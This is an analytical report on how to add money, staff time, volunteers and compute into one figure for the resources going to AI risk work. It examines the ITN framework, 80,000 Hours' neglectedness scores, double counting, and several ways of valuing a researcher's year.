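# Adding up money, researcher time, compute and attention in one measure of effort on AI risk

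## Why a count of resources needs a common unit

AI safety work aims to keep advanced AI from causing large-scale harm, whether because people misuse it or because it acts in ways its developers didn't intend. It includes technical research on training, testing and monitoring AI models, work on laws and standards for them, and recruiting and funding people to do this work.

Foundations, companies, governments and volunteers support work on AI risk with money, working time, computing power (usually called compute), political attention, or permission to examine AI models that outsiders cannot normally see. A donor with $1,000 or a graduate choosing a career would like to know how much support there already is before adding to it. To answer with a single figure, somebody has to decide how many dollars a researcher's year is worth, how to value a gift of computing time, and whether such different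 things can be added together at all.

### The framework behind the question

Most of the demand for a single figure comes from the importance, tractability and neglectedness (ITN) framework, a method of choosing among the world's problems. According to the Effective Altruism Forum's reference entry *ITN framework* (2022), Holden Karnofsky developed it around 2013 at GiveWell Labs, the grantmaking project that became Open Philanthropy and is now called Coefficient Giving. Owen Cotton-Barratt worked out a quantitative version in late 2014, which the career advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours later published.

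Informally, importance is how much good solving the problem would do, tractability is how easily people can make progress on it, and neglectedness is how few resources already go to it. 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* expresses each of these as a ratio. The numbers in the last column are invented.

| Factor | Formal definition | Example |
|---|---|---|
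| Importance | good done ÷ % of the problem solved | 1,000 years of healthy life for each 1% solved |
| Tractability | % of the problem solved ÷ % increase in resources | 0.1% solved for each 1% increase |
| Neglectedness | % increase in resources ÷ extra dollar | 0.00001% for each dollar added to $10 million |

Multiplying the three factors cancels "% of the problem solved" and "% increase in resources", leaving good done per extra dollar. In the example, that is 1,000 × 0.1 × 0.00001 = 0.001 years of healthy life per dollar, or one year for $1,000. This matches the direct calculation, in which a 1% increase in resources costs $100,000 and solves 0.1% of the problem, yielding 100 healthy years. Kwa (2022), in *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)*, points out that another resource, such as researcher-hours, can replace the dollar, so that the product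 is the good done by one more unit of that resource.

People do not always use "neglectedness" this way. The post *Importance, Neglectedness, Tractability (Effective Altruism Definitions Sequence)* defines it as the good that one additional person would do, which is close to what the whole formula is meant to calculate. Oesterheld (2017), in *Complications in evaluating neglectedness*, suspects that most people look at the resources already invested, because those are easier to measure, and argues that it is difficult to estimate the value of the next unit from them. That estimate depends mainly on how fast returns diminish.

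### Why the size of the total matters

As it stands, the multiplication is true by definition. Moorhouse (2024), in *Beware point estimates of problem difficulty*, calls this bare version assumption-free, and adds that for the same reason it carries no information on its own about the prospects of further work. The information comes in with an assumption: that importance (I) and tractability (T) stay the same as total resources (R) grow. Then

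total impact = I × T × log(R), give or take a constant,

and the value of one more unit is the slope of that curve,

I × T ÷ R.

Each doubling of resources produces the same amount of progress, so the value of the next unit is inversely proportional to the total. An analyst who records a total of $30 million when the true total is $10 million will value the next dollar at a third of what it is worth, and will conclude that a healthy year costs $3,000 when it costs $1,000.

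Threefold differences are plausible in this field. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, a digest that the grantmaking platform Manifund keeps up to date, lists the main philanthropic funders. Its rows as of November 2026 add up to about $566 million for 2025 and $1.85 billion expected for 2026. Anyone still working from the 2025 sum would overestimate the value of the next dollar by a factor of about three. The 2026 sum is less reliable, because several of its rows are targets, two of its funders have no figure for 2025, and over half of it is the $1 billion that Coefficient Giving is allocating to catastrophic risks, a category wider than AI.

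There are reasons to expect roughly logarithmic returns. In *Areas of endeavour*, Cotton-Barratt considers a field with many separate problems whose difficulty varies over several orders of magnitude, with about as many needing around 10 units of work as needing around 100 or 1,000. He supposes that the harder problems are no more valuable to solve. If people take the easiest first, each batch needs about ten times as much work as the one before and brings about the same benefit. He also used a spreadsheet to simulate people who cannot tell which problems are easy and so spread their effort evenly over all of them. With 100 equally valuable problems, each 5% harder than the one before, an extra unit of work at 1,000 units achieved about a quarter of what it achieved at 200, where the logarithmic rule predicts a fifth. Between 1,000 and 2,000 units, the value of an extra unit fell by a factor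 of 1.4, where the rule predicts 2, though with 200 problems in the model it fell by 1.9. Value fell more slowly than the rule predicts in all three comparisons, so if people work this way, a total three times too high would make the next dollar look worth less than it is, but somewhat more than a third of its real value. Cotton-Barratt's companion post *The law of logarithmic returns* (2015) cites evidence from drug approvals, experience curves (the fall in a product's cost as an industry makes more of it), quality of life and the history of research.

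Not every problem has diminishing returns from the start. Kwa's example is a heap of rubbish in the back yard, where each load costs about the same to haul away. *The Significance Persistence Contingency Framework* (MacAskill, Thomas and Vallinder, 2022) explains that when returns are constant, the newest worker achieves as much as the average one, and a large existing total is no reason to put effort elsewhere. A commenter on Kwa's post gives an example of returns that increase at first. When COVID-19 appeared, nobody had spent anything on a vaccine for it, yet going from $1 million to $2 million would have brought no appreciable chance of success, while going from $100 billion to $200 billion would have. The same commenter describes the logarithmic model as "essentially an ignorance prior", meaning a starting assumption for someone who knows little about the problem's structure.

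People often describe the central technical problem of AI safety, getting advanced systems to pursue the goals their developers intend, as all-or-nothing, so that solving most of it achieves nothing. Moorhouse shows that even then, uncertainty about how much effort is required makes the expected returns follow a smooth curve. Suppose the required effort lies between a lower bound x and an upper bound y, with every order of magnitude between them equally likely, and the world has so far spent E without success being assured. The chance that one more unit of effort is decisive is then 1 ÷ (E × log(y/x)), which is again inversely proportional to the total already spent.

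For a wrong total to do damage, tractability must also have been estimated without using that total. MacAskill and colleagues write progress per unit of work as tractability × 1/W, where W is the work done on the problem and tractability is progress per percentage increase in W. If the same wrong W goes into both factors, the error cancels. But people seldom measure tractability that way. They judge it separately or use a rule of thumb such as Kwa's, that under logarithmic returns most problems lie within a factor of ten of a baseline, in either direction. The baseline is a 10% chance that one doubling of resources solves the problem. With either method, the error in W carries over in full to the estimate of progress per unit of work.

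### What goes into a total

Anyone counting resources has to choose a period before converting them to a common unit. A stock is what exists at a moment, and a flow is what people use over a period, usually a year. The nonprofit OpenAI Foundation's large stake in the company OpenAI is a stock, while the $250 million that Manifund expects the foundation to give in 2026 is a flow. Counting the stake alongside other funders' yearly grants would be like adding one person's savings to another's salary.

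Strictly, the diminishing-returns argument is about everything invested so far, since past work used up the easy problems. 80,000 Hours scores problems by annual spending because it is far easier to find, but its *Why the problem you work on is the biggest driver of your impact* defines neglectedness by the effort others will invest in future. These measures diverge in a fast-growing field. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which makes most of its grants on AI risk, went from $35 million in 2025 to $64 million in 2026, a rise of 83%. Its lifetime total rose by only 42%, if the published figure of about $216 million includes the 2026 grants. If this fund were the whole field, the next dollar would seem to have lost 45% of its value in a year based on the annual figures, but 30% based on the cumulative ones. In this report, a resource total means the amount used in a year, as it does in most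 published estimates, and is only a rough proxy for the cumulative amount.

Working time is measured in full-time equivalents (FTE). One FTE is one person's full-time work for a year, so two researchers who each work half-time count as one. Counting FTEs still requires judgement about whom to include. Coefficient Giving has 217 staff, of whom 119 work on grants, and 43 of those are on AI-focused teams. Manifund puts Coefficient Giving's AI safety staff at 75 FTE because it adds a share of the people in operations, communications and partnerships to the 43. Neither number is wrong, but a list will mislead if it includes a share of these other staff for some organisations and not for others.

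Direct effort is work that people do to solve the problem, and indirect effort helps to solve it as a by-product of something else. 80,000 Hours gives the example of ageing. Few institutes study how to prevent its causes, but biomedical research in general has far more money and has probably produced most of the progress. 80,000 Hours usually counts only direct effort and accounts for indirect effort when it estimates tractability, because doubling the direct work will achieve less where indirect work has already tried the promising approaches. This is reasonable as long as the problem is defined the same way throughout. Measuring importance for a broad problem but counting resources for only a narrow part of it will make almost anything look neglected.

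Two more terms describe what an input is worth rather than what somebody paid for it. Opportunity cost is the value of the best alternative use given up. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan (2026) models an AI company that divides its compute among safety research, customers and capability research, which makes its AI more powerful. Extra compute for safety must come from one of the other two uses, and Gan compares them by measuring both opportunity costs in services lost to customers. A shadow price is what one more unit of an input would be worth to the goal, whether or not anyone can buy it at that price. If a month with an unreleased model would advance a team's research as much as another $50,000 in grants, the shadow price of that month is $50,000, even though the model's owner doesn't sell access.

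### Counting the same effort twice

Suppose a charity has an annual budget of $2 million, of which $1.5 million goes on pay and benefits for its ten staff. A survey of money in the field would correctly record $2 million, and a survey of people would correctly record ten FTE. Someone who wants a single total might then convert the ten FTE at $150,000 each, add the resulting $1.5 million to the budget and report $3.5 million. This counts the staff twice, because the budget already includes their pay, and it inflates the total by 75%. If every organisation in a field were like this one, the same error would make the next dollar look only 57% as valuable as it is, assuming logarithmic returns.

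We can avoid counting paid staff twice by counting the budget but not the staff it pays, or by adding the cost of the ten staff to the $500,000 spent on rent, computing and travel. An unpaid volunteer's time belongs in the total either way, because no budget includes it. Arguably, so does whatever a paid employee contributes beyond the value of her pay.

Even a count of money alone can include the same dollars twice, when one funder gives through another. The AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund made 17 grants worth $1.75 million through its Manifund account in 2025. If the $6 million that Manifund lists for itself that year includes those grants, the same dollars appear in two rows. Manifund acknowledges that some funding may be counted twice in this way but doubts that it changes the overall picture, which is plausible because a single funder supplies more than half the total. Salaries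 create a much bigger risk of double counting, because nearly every paid researcher's time is also covered by somebody's budget.

A careful count can avoid all this and still not settle which unit to use. 80,000 Hours defines neglectedness by how many "people, or dollars" go to a problem, and its scoring table has a column for each, but the definition doesn't say which to choose. If the invented field with its $10 million employs 50 people, one more person is a 2% increase, which by the formula yields 200 healthy years, the same as an extra $200,000. If it employs 20 people, one more is a 5% increase and yields 500 healthy years, the same as an extra $500,000. This exchange rate between people and dollars comes from dividing the field's total dollars by its number of people, not from evidence about what a person can do.

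Estimating total effort requires a rate for converting each input, such as a researcher's year, a block of compute or access to a model, into the common unit. It also requires a separate judgment about whether it makes sense to add the converted amounts. Compute and researchers are complementary inputs, so each is more useful with more of the other. Ten million dollars' worth of compute may be priced accurately and still contribute almost nothing if there are no researchers to run experiments on it.

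## The exchange rates in the 80,000 Hours scoring table

The best-known published exchange rates between people and dollars come from a table that 80,000 Hours designed to score neglectedness. The table has columns for direct annual spending, full-time staff and active supporters. A higher score means a more neglected problem.

| Annual spending | Full-time staff | Active supporters | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
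| Up to $100,000 | Up to 1 | Up to 1,000 | 12 |
| $1 million | 10 | 10,000 | 10 |
| $10 million | 100 | 100,000 | 8 |
| $100 million | 1,000 | 1 million | 6 |
| $1 billion | 10,000 | 10 million | 4 |
| $10 billion | 100,000 | 100 million | 2 |
| $100 billion | 1 million | 1 billion | 0 |

Amounts in the same row get the same score. The top row lists $100,000 a year, one full-time worker and 1,000 supporters, so one worker counts as much as $100,000 a year and one supporter as much as $100 a year. All three columns grow tenfold from one row to the next, so these rates are the same in every row.

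The exchange rates are also the same for every problem, whereas the invented $10 million field had $200,000 per person if it employed 50 people and $500,000 if it employed 20. This affects anyone choosing a career, because 80,000 Hours also converts a problem's combined scores into the good that one extra person would do. At $100,000 per worker, a newcomer to that field adds 1% to its resources, rather than 2% or 5%.

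### Calculating a score

Each tenfold increase in spending lowers the score by 2 points, so

score = 12 − 2 × log₁₀(annual spending ÷ $100,000).

For staff, the number of workers replaces the fraction in brackets. For supporters, their number divided by 1,000 replaces it. A problem that receives $3 million a year has 30 times the base amount. The logarithm of 30 is about 1.477, so the score is 12 − 2 × 1.477, or about 9.05. Spending of $300 billion is 3 million times the base amount, which gives 12 − 2 × 6.477, or about −0.95, although the table stops at 0.

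80,000 Hours is reluctant to give very high scores, because even obscure problems usually have some group working on them that an analyst may not know about. Unless it has searched thoroughly, it assumes at least $1 million a year goes to a problem, which limits the score to 10.

### Taking the largest input

Most problems receive more than one kind of input. The rule for combining them is to use whichever column gives the lowest score, which amounts to converting everything to dollars and keeping only the largest figure:

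resource total = the largest of spending, $100,000 × staff, and $100 × supporters.

80,000 Hours explains that the lowest-scoring column is where most of the resources are. Using that column alone is a good approximation when one input is much larger than the others. If the second-largest input is a tenth of the largest, adding it would lower the score by only 0.08.

The rule also avoids counting paid staff twice. The charity with a $2 million budget and ten employees scores 9.4 for spending and 10 for staff. The lower score corresponds to the correct total of $2 million, whereas adding the staff at the table's rate would give $3 million. The staff column doesn't affect the score in any field that spends more than $100,000 per worker.

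But when the inputs really are separate, the rule leaves some of them out. Suppose a problem receives $10 million for equipment and travel, the full-time work of 100 unpaid volunteers, and the backing of 100,000 other people. Each of these is worth $10 million at the table's rates and scores 8, so the problem scores 8. Together they are worth $30 million, which would score 7.05. The rule therefore understates the total by a factor of three and makes the score about one point too high. With three columns the error can't be larger, because the total is never more than three times the largest input. 80,000 Hours regards a difference of 3 points or less between two problems as a close call, so one point will seldom change its comparisons. But someone who uses the rule's total to estimate the value of the next dollar would overestimate that value by a factor of three.

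The table can also mislead when money grows faster than the number of people. If the budget of a field with 50 workers rises from $10 million to $100 million, its score falls from 8 to 6, which makes one more worker seem worth a tenth as much as before. But the new money may have made another worker more valuable. Somebody from 80,000 Hours recognised this possibility in a reply to *Against neglectedness*, a critique of the framework, and wondered whether to multiply the square root of funding by the square root of talent instead of taking the largest input, which is still the published rule.

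80,000 Hours illustrates the rule with a problem that has $10 billion a year and 1,000 full-time workers. It says the money dominates, so the score is "4, not 6". The table gives 6 for 1,000 workers, but it gives 2 for $10 billion and 4 for $1 billion, so either the amount or the score in the example is probably a slip. An earlier version of the article had "4, not 8", which suggests that somebody corrected the staff score and overlooked the money score. The mistake doesn't affect the rule, but a reader who trusted the example over the table would overstate the neglectedness of a $10 billion problem by a factor of ten.

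St Jules (2020), in *Biases in our estimates of Scale, Neglectedness and Solvability?*, found a larger discrepancy in a score that 80,000 Hours had published. The organisation gave health in poor countries a 2 for neglectedness but put spending there at about $300 billion a year, which should score −0.95 by the formula. St Jules suggests that the higher score might be right if much of the money is spent ineffectively, or if fewer than a million people work on the problem. The number of people can't explain it, because under the largest-input rule a high score for staff never overrides a low one for spending. Ineffective spending could, but a score of 2 corresponds to $10 billion, so the average dollar would have to achieve a thirtieth of what a well-spent dollar does, and the table includes no such discount. St Jules also suspects that people who never see negative scores assume they are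 impossible and adjust their estimates upwards.

### Counting only direct effort

The spending and staff columns count only direct effort, a convention 80,000 Hours adopted when it rewrote the framework in early 2017. Until then it had also tried to count resources that might solve a problem by accident, which "proved impractical", according to its announcement, *Changes to how 80,000 Hours prioritises the world's problems*. Indirect effort is hard to measure, and how much of it helps is even harder to estimate.

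80,000 Hours relies on its score for solvability, its name for tractability, to make up for the omission. The score depends on how much of the problem doubling direct effort would solve. It is 8 if doubling effort would solve the whole problem, 6 if it would solve 10%, 4 if it would solve 1%, and so on.

Suppose a problem receives $10 million of direct effort, plus indirect effort as useful as another $90 million. Suppose also that doubling all of this would solve 10% of the problem. An analyst who counts everything scores the problem 6 for neglectedness and 6 for solvability, a total of 12. An analyst who counts only direct effort scores it 8 for neglectedness. But doubling the direct effort raises the useful total only from $100 million to $110 million, which under logarithmic returns solves about 1.4% of the problem and scores 4.3 for solvability. This analyst's total is 12.3, almost the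 same as the first. The totals differ slightly because a doubling is a large step; for a 1% increase, the two methods would agree almost exactly.

This works only if the analyst considers a doubling of the direct effort alone. Suppose she sees fast progress on the problem, doesn't notice that most of it came from indirect work, and gives the problem 6 for solvability. The sum is then 14, and the problem looks ten times as promising as it is. A rule of thumb for tractability, such as Kwa's, can lead to the same mistake because it ignores who did the earlier work. The correction for indirect effort also relies on solvability, the least dependable of the three scores. 80,000 Hours describes it as typically the hardest factor to score, and says the scores usually come from judgement calls when a problem needs new techniques.

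The method also fails when there is almost no direct effort to double. *Against neglectedness* points out that any increase from zero is infinite or undefined as a percentage. A problem that has received only indirect effort would be infinitely neglected, and doubling the direct effort would achieve nothing. Assuming at least $1 million of direct effort avoids this, as long as the analyst also scores solvability by asking what a second $1 million would achieve.

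Correcting for indirect effort can make a large difference in AI safety. *The academic contribution to AI safety seems large*, a 2020 post, estimates the effort that the usual counts leave out. It starts with the 84,000 to 103,000 academic computer scientists working on AI and multiplies that number by the share of their work that bears on the long-term problem, including research on making AI more capable where that overlaps with safety. It then subtracts 80%, on the assumption that such work is less useful than research aimed directly at the problem. The post concludes that academics contribute at least roughly as much as the dedicated researchers, though it treats the particular numbers as unreliable.

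If 1% of the work of 84,000 academics were relevant, they would equal 840 people before the discount and 168 after it. In 2017, 80,000 Hours estimated that fewer than 100 people were working directly on AI safety. One commenter on the post argued that the discount should be much larger because the core problems need focused attention, and guessed that dedicated researchers do about 70% of the valuable work. With 100 dedicated researchers, the academics would then equal about 43 people rather than 168. Another commenter compared the argument to saying that animal welfare is not neglected because so many academics study animals. An analyst who leaves the academics out of the neglectedness score still has to take a side in this dispute to score solvability.

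### Precision and the reasons for the rates

80,000 Hours advises readers to be very skeptical of the combined scores, since each component score is imprecise and adding them increases the uncertainty. It is reasonably confident that one problem is a better choice than another only when their combined scores differ by at least 4 points, a factor of 100. The scores imply that work on some problems is 10,000 times as effective as work on others, but 80,000 Hours doesn't believe the real differences are so large.

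Averaging scores can also introduce an error, as St Jules explains. Suppose an analyst thinks that annual spending on a problem is equally likely to be $1 million or $100 million. The scores are 10 and 6, and their average, 8, corresponds to $10 million. But under logarithmic returns, the next dollar is worth 100 times as much if spending is $1 million as if it is $100 million. Its expected value is therefore the same as in a field with about $2 million, which scores 9.4. Averaging the scores makes the next dollar look a fifth as valuable as it is.

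80,000 Hours has since stopped publishing such scores with its rankings. In a reply to *Should 80,000 Hours be more transparent about how they rank*, its website director, Arden, said that the calculations had not really driven the organisation's views and that the numbers gave "a misleading sense of precision". The three factors still strongly influence the rankings. *Global health* now describes the problem as much less neglected than most others 80,000 Hours prioritises, and gives the $300 billion but no score. The scoring table remains online.

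80,000 Hours gives no reason for its rates of $100,000 per worker and $100 per supporter. In a similar table for the scale of a problem, which sets economic growth beside years of healthy life, it acknowledges that the trade-offs are its own judgement calls and that it doesn't fully explain them. It makes no such comment about the neglectedness columns. The rates look like round numbers chosen for convenience. The last row equates 1 billion supporters with "everyone", although the world has about eight billion people. It is also unclear what a supporter does that is worth $100 a year, or whether supporters belong in a resource total. The figure for workers is easier to interpret, because $100,000 could be a rough estimate of the cost of employing somebody for a year.

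## Valuing researcher time by what it costs

Suppose a nonprofit pays a safety researcher $150,000 a year. Based on pay in a 2026 company filing, she could earn several times as much at a frontier lab, one of the companies that build the most advanced AI models. Four ways of defining the cost of employing her for a year give results that differ by as much as a factor of 17.

| Method | What goes in | Value of her year |
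|---|---|---|
| Salary plus overhead | Her pay, benefits and share of office costs | $269,000 |
| Forgone wage | What a frontier lab would pay her | $1.28 million |
| Replacement | Pay and benefits of an equally good substitute, plus the cost of finding one | $239,000 to $486,000 |
| Standard volunteer rate | Average US hourly earnings plus some benefits | $75,000 |

### Salary plus overhead

The nonprofit also pays for benefits such as health insurance on top of her salary. Independent Sector's *Value of Volunteer Time* (2026), a guide from an association of American charities and foundations, cites government data in which benefits make up 31.4% of total compensation in the private sector. If the same share applies to her, her $150,000 salary is 68.6% of her total compensation, which is about $219,000. The real figure is probably lower, because the cost of health insurance doesn't rise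 in proportion to salary. If her share of rent, computing and travel is $50,000, the same as for each employee of the ten-person charity described earlier, she costs about $269,000 in all.

Across a whole field, these costs add up to the organisations' budgets, so the method counts each dollar once. An analyst who values compute separately has to subtract it from the overhead first.

However, the result changes with pay even when the work stays the same. A raise to $200,000 would increase her cost by 27%. If she gave up her pay and benefits, her year of research would count as $50,000. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum post *NGOs should account for this in cost-effectiveness calculations* mentions such a case, somebody who manages a Manifund fund without a salary.

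### The forgone wage

Her time also has an opportunity cost, which is what she would earn in her best-paid alternative. Kabir (2026), in *Anthropic's employee bill hit $1.7 billion in one quarter*, reports from Anthropic's updated prospectus that compensation costs an average of $106,920 per employee per month, or $1.28 million a year. Her nonprofit pays $219,000 of this in salary and benefits, so she forgoes the remaining $1.06 million. If we count the difference as a donation, she herself contributes 83% of the value of her time.

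The average is only a rough guide to what she would earn, because it covers sales and security staff as well as researchers and depends heavily on company stock. *Anthropic's potential $2 trillion IPO could turn staff into millionaires* (Fore, 2026) gives base salaries of $320,000 to $405,000 for the company's staff software engineers. On base salary alone, she forgoes $170,000 to $255,000. She also may not have an offer. If her chance of getting such a job is one in four, her expected sacrifice is a quarter of the $1.06 million, or about $266,000.

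Other companies pay in the same range or far above it. Fore (2026), in *OpenAI is paying workers $1.5 million in stock-based compensation on average*, describes that average as the highest for any tech startup in history. *Big AI Lures Talent With Huge Pay* reports that Meta offered packages in 2025 worth up to $300 million over four years, or $75 million a year. Epoch AI's *The economics of superstar AI researchers* (2026) gives ballpark estimates from about $50,000 for a postdoc to more than $30 million for the most sought-after researchers.

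People disagree about whether taking the lower-paid job is a donation. In *Ask Giving What We Can anything, all week* (2024), a discussion with an organisation whose members pledge to give away 10% of their income, one participant argued that somebody who turns down $2X to do good for $X is already donating close to $X. Luke Moore, replying for the organisation, said that only giving up part of the salary available in a person's current job counts towards the pledge. A commenter on *NGOs should account for this in cost-effectiveness calculations* thinks a pledge should count as fulfilled if somebody works for a highly effective charity at well below the market rate. This disagreement is about how much the person has sacrificed, but a resource total has to record how much the field has received. The two amounts are equal only if lab pay measures the value of safety work.

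It might, because companies that compete for staff will pay up to what another employee adds to their profits, so a high offer is evidence that the person is good at something difficult. But the amount reflects what the person's skills are worth to a company with a very large market. Epoch AI points out that ChatGPT has almost a billion users, so a slight improvement in the model can be worth a great deal. Small differences in ability can then produce large differences in pay, especially when several good researchers can't do the work of one excellent one. In Epoch AI's example, a lab can run ten large experiments at a time. A top researcher gets insights from three of them and a very good one from two, and hiring more of the very good ones doesn't help, because they learn from the same two. If the top researcher earns ten times as much for 1.5 times the insights, pay exaggerates the difference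 between them almost sevenfold.

Some of what labs pay for may have no equivalent in safety work. Top researchers know the results of expensive experiments that rival companies haven't run, and that knowledge is worth money to a rival but perhaps little to a nonprofit. Epoch AI also suggests that the race between companies could push pay beyond what the work is worth to society. Lab pay could also understate the value of a safety researcher's time, since nobody pays her for preventing harm to people who aren't customers. We therefore can't correct the forgone wage with a standard discount.

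Suppose the nonprofit pays two people the same salary for equally useful research, but only one of them could get a job at Anthropic. The forgone-wage method values her year at $1.28 million and his at $219,000. If Anthropic doubled its pay, the method would double the value of her year even if she did no more research. The same problem would arise if her alternative were a job in finance or surgery.

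The evidence is somewhat better if she would do similar safety research at the lab, because the lab would then be paying for that kind of work. But it would be paying for the benefit to its products and reputation, and her pay would still depend on the size of its market.

Her choice does cost the field money in one way, through smaller donations. If she had taken the lab job and given 10% of her compensation to safety nonprofits, they would have received $128,000 a year. If she gives 10% of her present salary, they receive $15,000. The $113,000 difference matters when she is choosing a career, but it doesn't belong in a total of the resources people actually use.

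### The cost of a replacement

The nonprofit could ask what it would have to spend to get the same research from somebody else, instead of what the researcher could earn elsewhere. Suppose that finding and training a new person costs $60,000 and that people stay for three years on average, which adds $20,000 a year. If an equally good candidate would accept $150,000, the replacement cost is $239,000 a year. If the only equally good candidates want $320,000, the bottom of Anthropic's range for staff software engineers, the replacement cost is $486,000 a year, assuming that benefits are the same share of compensation.

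This method gives a salaried researcher and a volunteer the same value if they do the same work. Using actual salaries or forgone wages doesn't guarantee that, so this method is the best of the four for skilled unpaid research. But someone has to judge who counts as equally good, and for a few researchers there may be no equally good person to hire at any price. In Epoch AI's example, two very good researchers still get insights from only two experiments.

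It is also a poor way to value a whole field. The nonprofit may be able to fill one vacancy at $150,000 because a suitable candidate happens to be looking for work. Multiplying that cost by 500 researchers assumes that 500 such candidates are available, but trying to hire that many at once would probably drive up pay.

### A standard rate for unpaid time

Charities often value volunteers' work at a single hourly rate. The Do Good Institute's *NEW Value of Volunteer Time Jumps to $36.14* (2026) gives a US rate of $36.14 an hour, based on 2025 data. At that rate, a volunteer who works 40 hours a week, or 2,080 hours a year, contributes about $75,000 a year. If the researcher did her job unpaid, this rate would value her time at about a third of her current compensation.

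Independent Sector values an hour of volunteer time at the average hourly earnings of private-sector workers outside farming and management, plus 15.3% for benefits. It assumes that an organisation would have to pay this much for the work, so the rate is a replacement cost averaged over everything volunteers do. It ignores what volunteers earn in their own jobs, because a doctor or lawyer who volunteers often does something that requires no special training. The same reasoning counts against valuing a safety researcher's time at the wage she could earn elsewhere.

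Independent Sector appears to make a small mistake when it adds benefits to earnings. It multiplies the share of compensation that goes on benefits (31.4%) by the share of benefits that increase with each extra hour of work (48.8%), then adds the resulting 15.3% to earnings. But this is 15.3% of total compensation, which is about 22% of earnings. The corrected rate would be roughly $38.35 an hour, or $80,000 a year.

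A much bigger problem is that the rate is the same for somebody who puts out chairs at a conference and somebody who proves a theorem. American accounting rules let a nonprofit include donated services in its financial statements only if they require a specialised skill, and the general test is whether it would otherwise have bought them. Independent Sector notes that nonprofits can value such a skill using government wage data by occupation. For unpaid safety research, the wage for the relevant occupation would be a much better starting point than $36.14.

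### Reporting money and people side by side

Official statisticians have the same problem with research in general, and they count people separately instead of converting them into money. The OECD's *Frascati Manual 2015*, the international standard for statistics on research and development, recommends collecting research spending and the number of full-time equivalents (FTEs) on the same form and reporting them as separate figures.

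Spending includes what an organisation pays in wages, stock options, pension contributions and overhead. Some graduate students earn less than the market value of their research, but the OECD tells statisticians to record their actual pay, with "no inflated values". By the same principle, our researcher's forgone $1.06 million isn't research spending. The OECD is more flexible about buildings, and says it may be desirable to add an estimated market rent when a university uses premises free of charge.

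Only time spent on research counts toward the FTE figure, and nobody can count as more than one FTE. Volunteers usually add nothing to spending, but they count toward the FTE figure if their skills are comparable to employees', their work is systematically planned, and the project depends on their contribution.

The researcher therefore counts as $269,000 and one FTE at the nonprofit. She would count as $50,000 and one FTE if she worked there unpaid, and as at least $1.28 million and one FTE if she worked on a lab's safety team at average pay. Reporting both figures shows that only the money differs.

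These rules would need changes before anyone used them to count all work on AI risk. The OECD doesn't treat managing research grants as research, so none of Coefficient Giving's AI staff would count, whether there are 43 or 75 of them. It also includes the pay of cleaners and central finance staff in spending but leaves those staff out of the FTEs, so dividing spending by FTEs doesn't give the average cost of a researcher.

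### Dividing spending by a wage

Economists who need a single measure of research effort sometimes convert in the opposite direction, from money to people. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, use the formula

effective number of researchers = research spending ÷ wage of skilled workers.

Dividing research spending by a scientist's wage gives the number of scientists the money could hire if all of it went on wages. Clancy's OECD review, *Are ideas getting harder to find?*, gives an example in which an industry spends $20 million on research in 1950, when a scientist earns $20,000, and $80 million in 2000, when a scientist earns $80,000. The effective number of scientists is 1,000 in both years. If half the money goes on equipment and materials, the industry employs only 500.

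Without this correction, rising wages would look like rising effort, and research would seem to become less productive even if each scientist achieved as much as before. With the correction, Bloom and colleagues found that research effort on computer chips had grown 18-fold since 1971, while the number of transistors on a chip kept doubling about every two years. Their conclusion that ideas are getting harder to find is still disputed. An abstract in Marginal Revolution's *Growth is getting harder to find, not ideas* (2026) reports that American firms' patents per unit of research input have been increasing.

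Bloom and colleagues set the wage at the average income of American men with at least a bachelor's degree. They see an advantage in starting from spending rather than a headcount, because if a growing field has to hire less talented people, those people will earn less and so add less to the total. This works if differences in pay reflect differences in ability, which is doubtful for AI researchers. A researcher who earns $30 million would count as 600 postdocs, based on Epoch AI's estimates.

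The choice of wage matters a lot when lab pay rises quickly. Suppose a field has 80 nonprofit researchers who cost $200,000 each and 20 lab researchers who cost $600,000 each. The labs then double their pay, and nothing else changes.

| Measure of effort | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dollars | $28 million | $40 million | +43% |
| People | 100 | 100 | 0% |
| Effective researchers, using a general graduate wage of $100,000 | 280 | 400 | +43% |
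| Effective researchers, using the field's average cost per researcher | 100 | 100 | 0% |
| Effective researchers, using the labs' cost per researcher | 47 | 33 | −29% |

A general graduate wage, like the one Bloom and colleagues use, doesn't remove the effect of the labs' raise, because graduates elsewhere haven't had one. Using the labs' own pay makes effort seem to fall, because it assumes nonprofits have to hire at lab rates. The field's average cost per researcher gives a stable answer here, but calculating it requires knowing the number of researchers, which could be reported directly instead.

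The dollar total is misleading for a donor who can still hire a nonprofit researcher for $200,000. The gift adds 1% to the number of researchers both before and after the labs' raise, but its share of all spending falls from 0.71% to 0.5%. Under logarithmic returns, it would therefore appear to lose 30% of its value. If the nonprofits also had to double their pay, the gift would buy only half as much research, and it would be correct to halve its estimated value. Neither raise changes the number of researchers, but that number also wouldn't reflect any improvement in quality if higher pay brought better researchers into the field.

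## Valuing researcher time by what employers would give up for it

An organisation can lose much more when an employee leaves than it saves in pay. To measure the difference, several surveys have asked leaders how much money would make them indifferent to losing an employee.

Suppose the director of the safety researcher's nonprofit would need $300,000 to accept losing her for a year. The nonprofit would also save the $269,000 she costs, so her year is worth $569,000 to it. An analyst who already counts the nonprofit's budget should add only the $300,000 surplus over her cost.

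### Effective altruism organisations in 2017 and 2018

The best-known surveys cover organisations in effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good. AI risk is one of its causes, alongside global poverty and animal welfare. For 80,000 Hours' *What are the most important talent gaps in the effective altruism community?* (2017), 38 people, most of them leaders at 17 organisations, filled in a questionnaire. They named the compensation that would make them indifferent to a typical recent hire "not having been available for you or anyone to hire" for another three years. For 80,000 Hours' *What skills or experience are most needed within professional effective altruism* (2018), 37 people took part, and the question was now about the hire "having to stop working for you or anyone for the next 3 years". Not everyone answered. The 2018 article gives these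 results for both years:

| | Senior hire, 2017 | Senior hire, 2018 | Junior hire, 2017 | Junior hire, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers | 24 | 27 | 23 | 26 |
| 10th percentile | $500,000 | $380,000 | $30,000 | $60,000 |
| Median | $1 million | $3 million | $250,000 | $450,000 |
| Mean | $8.2 million | $7.4 million | $1.3 million | $1.05 million |
| 90th percentile | $19 million | $20 million | $1 million | $3.21 million |

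A few very large answers dominate the means. In 2017 the mean for a junior hire was higher than nine in ten of the answers. The original 2017 article gives a slightly lower mean for a senior hire, $7.6 million, and removing one outlier lowers it to $3.6 million. There were 24 answers, so that outlier must have been about $100 million.

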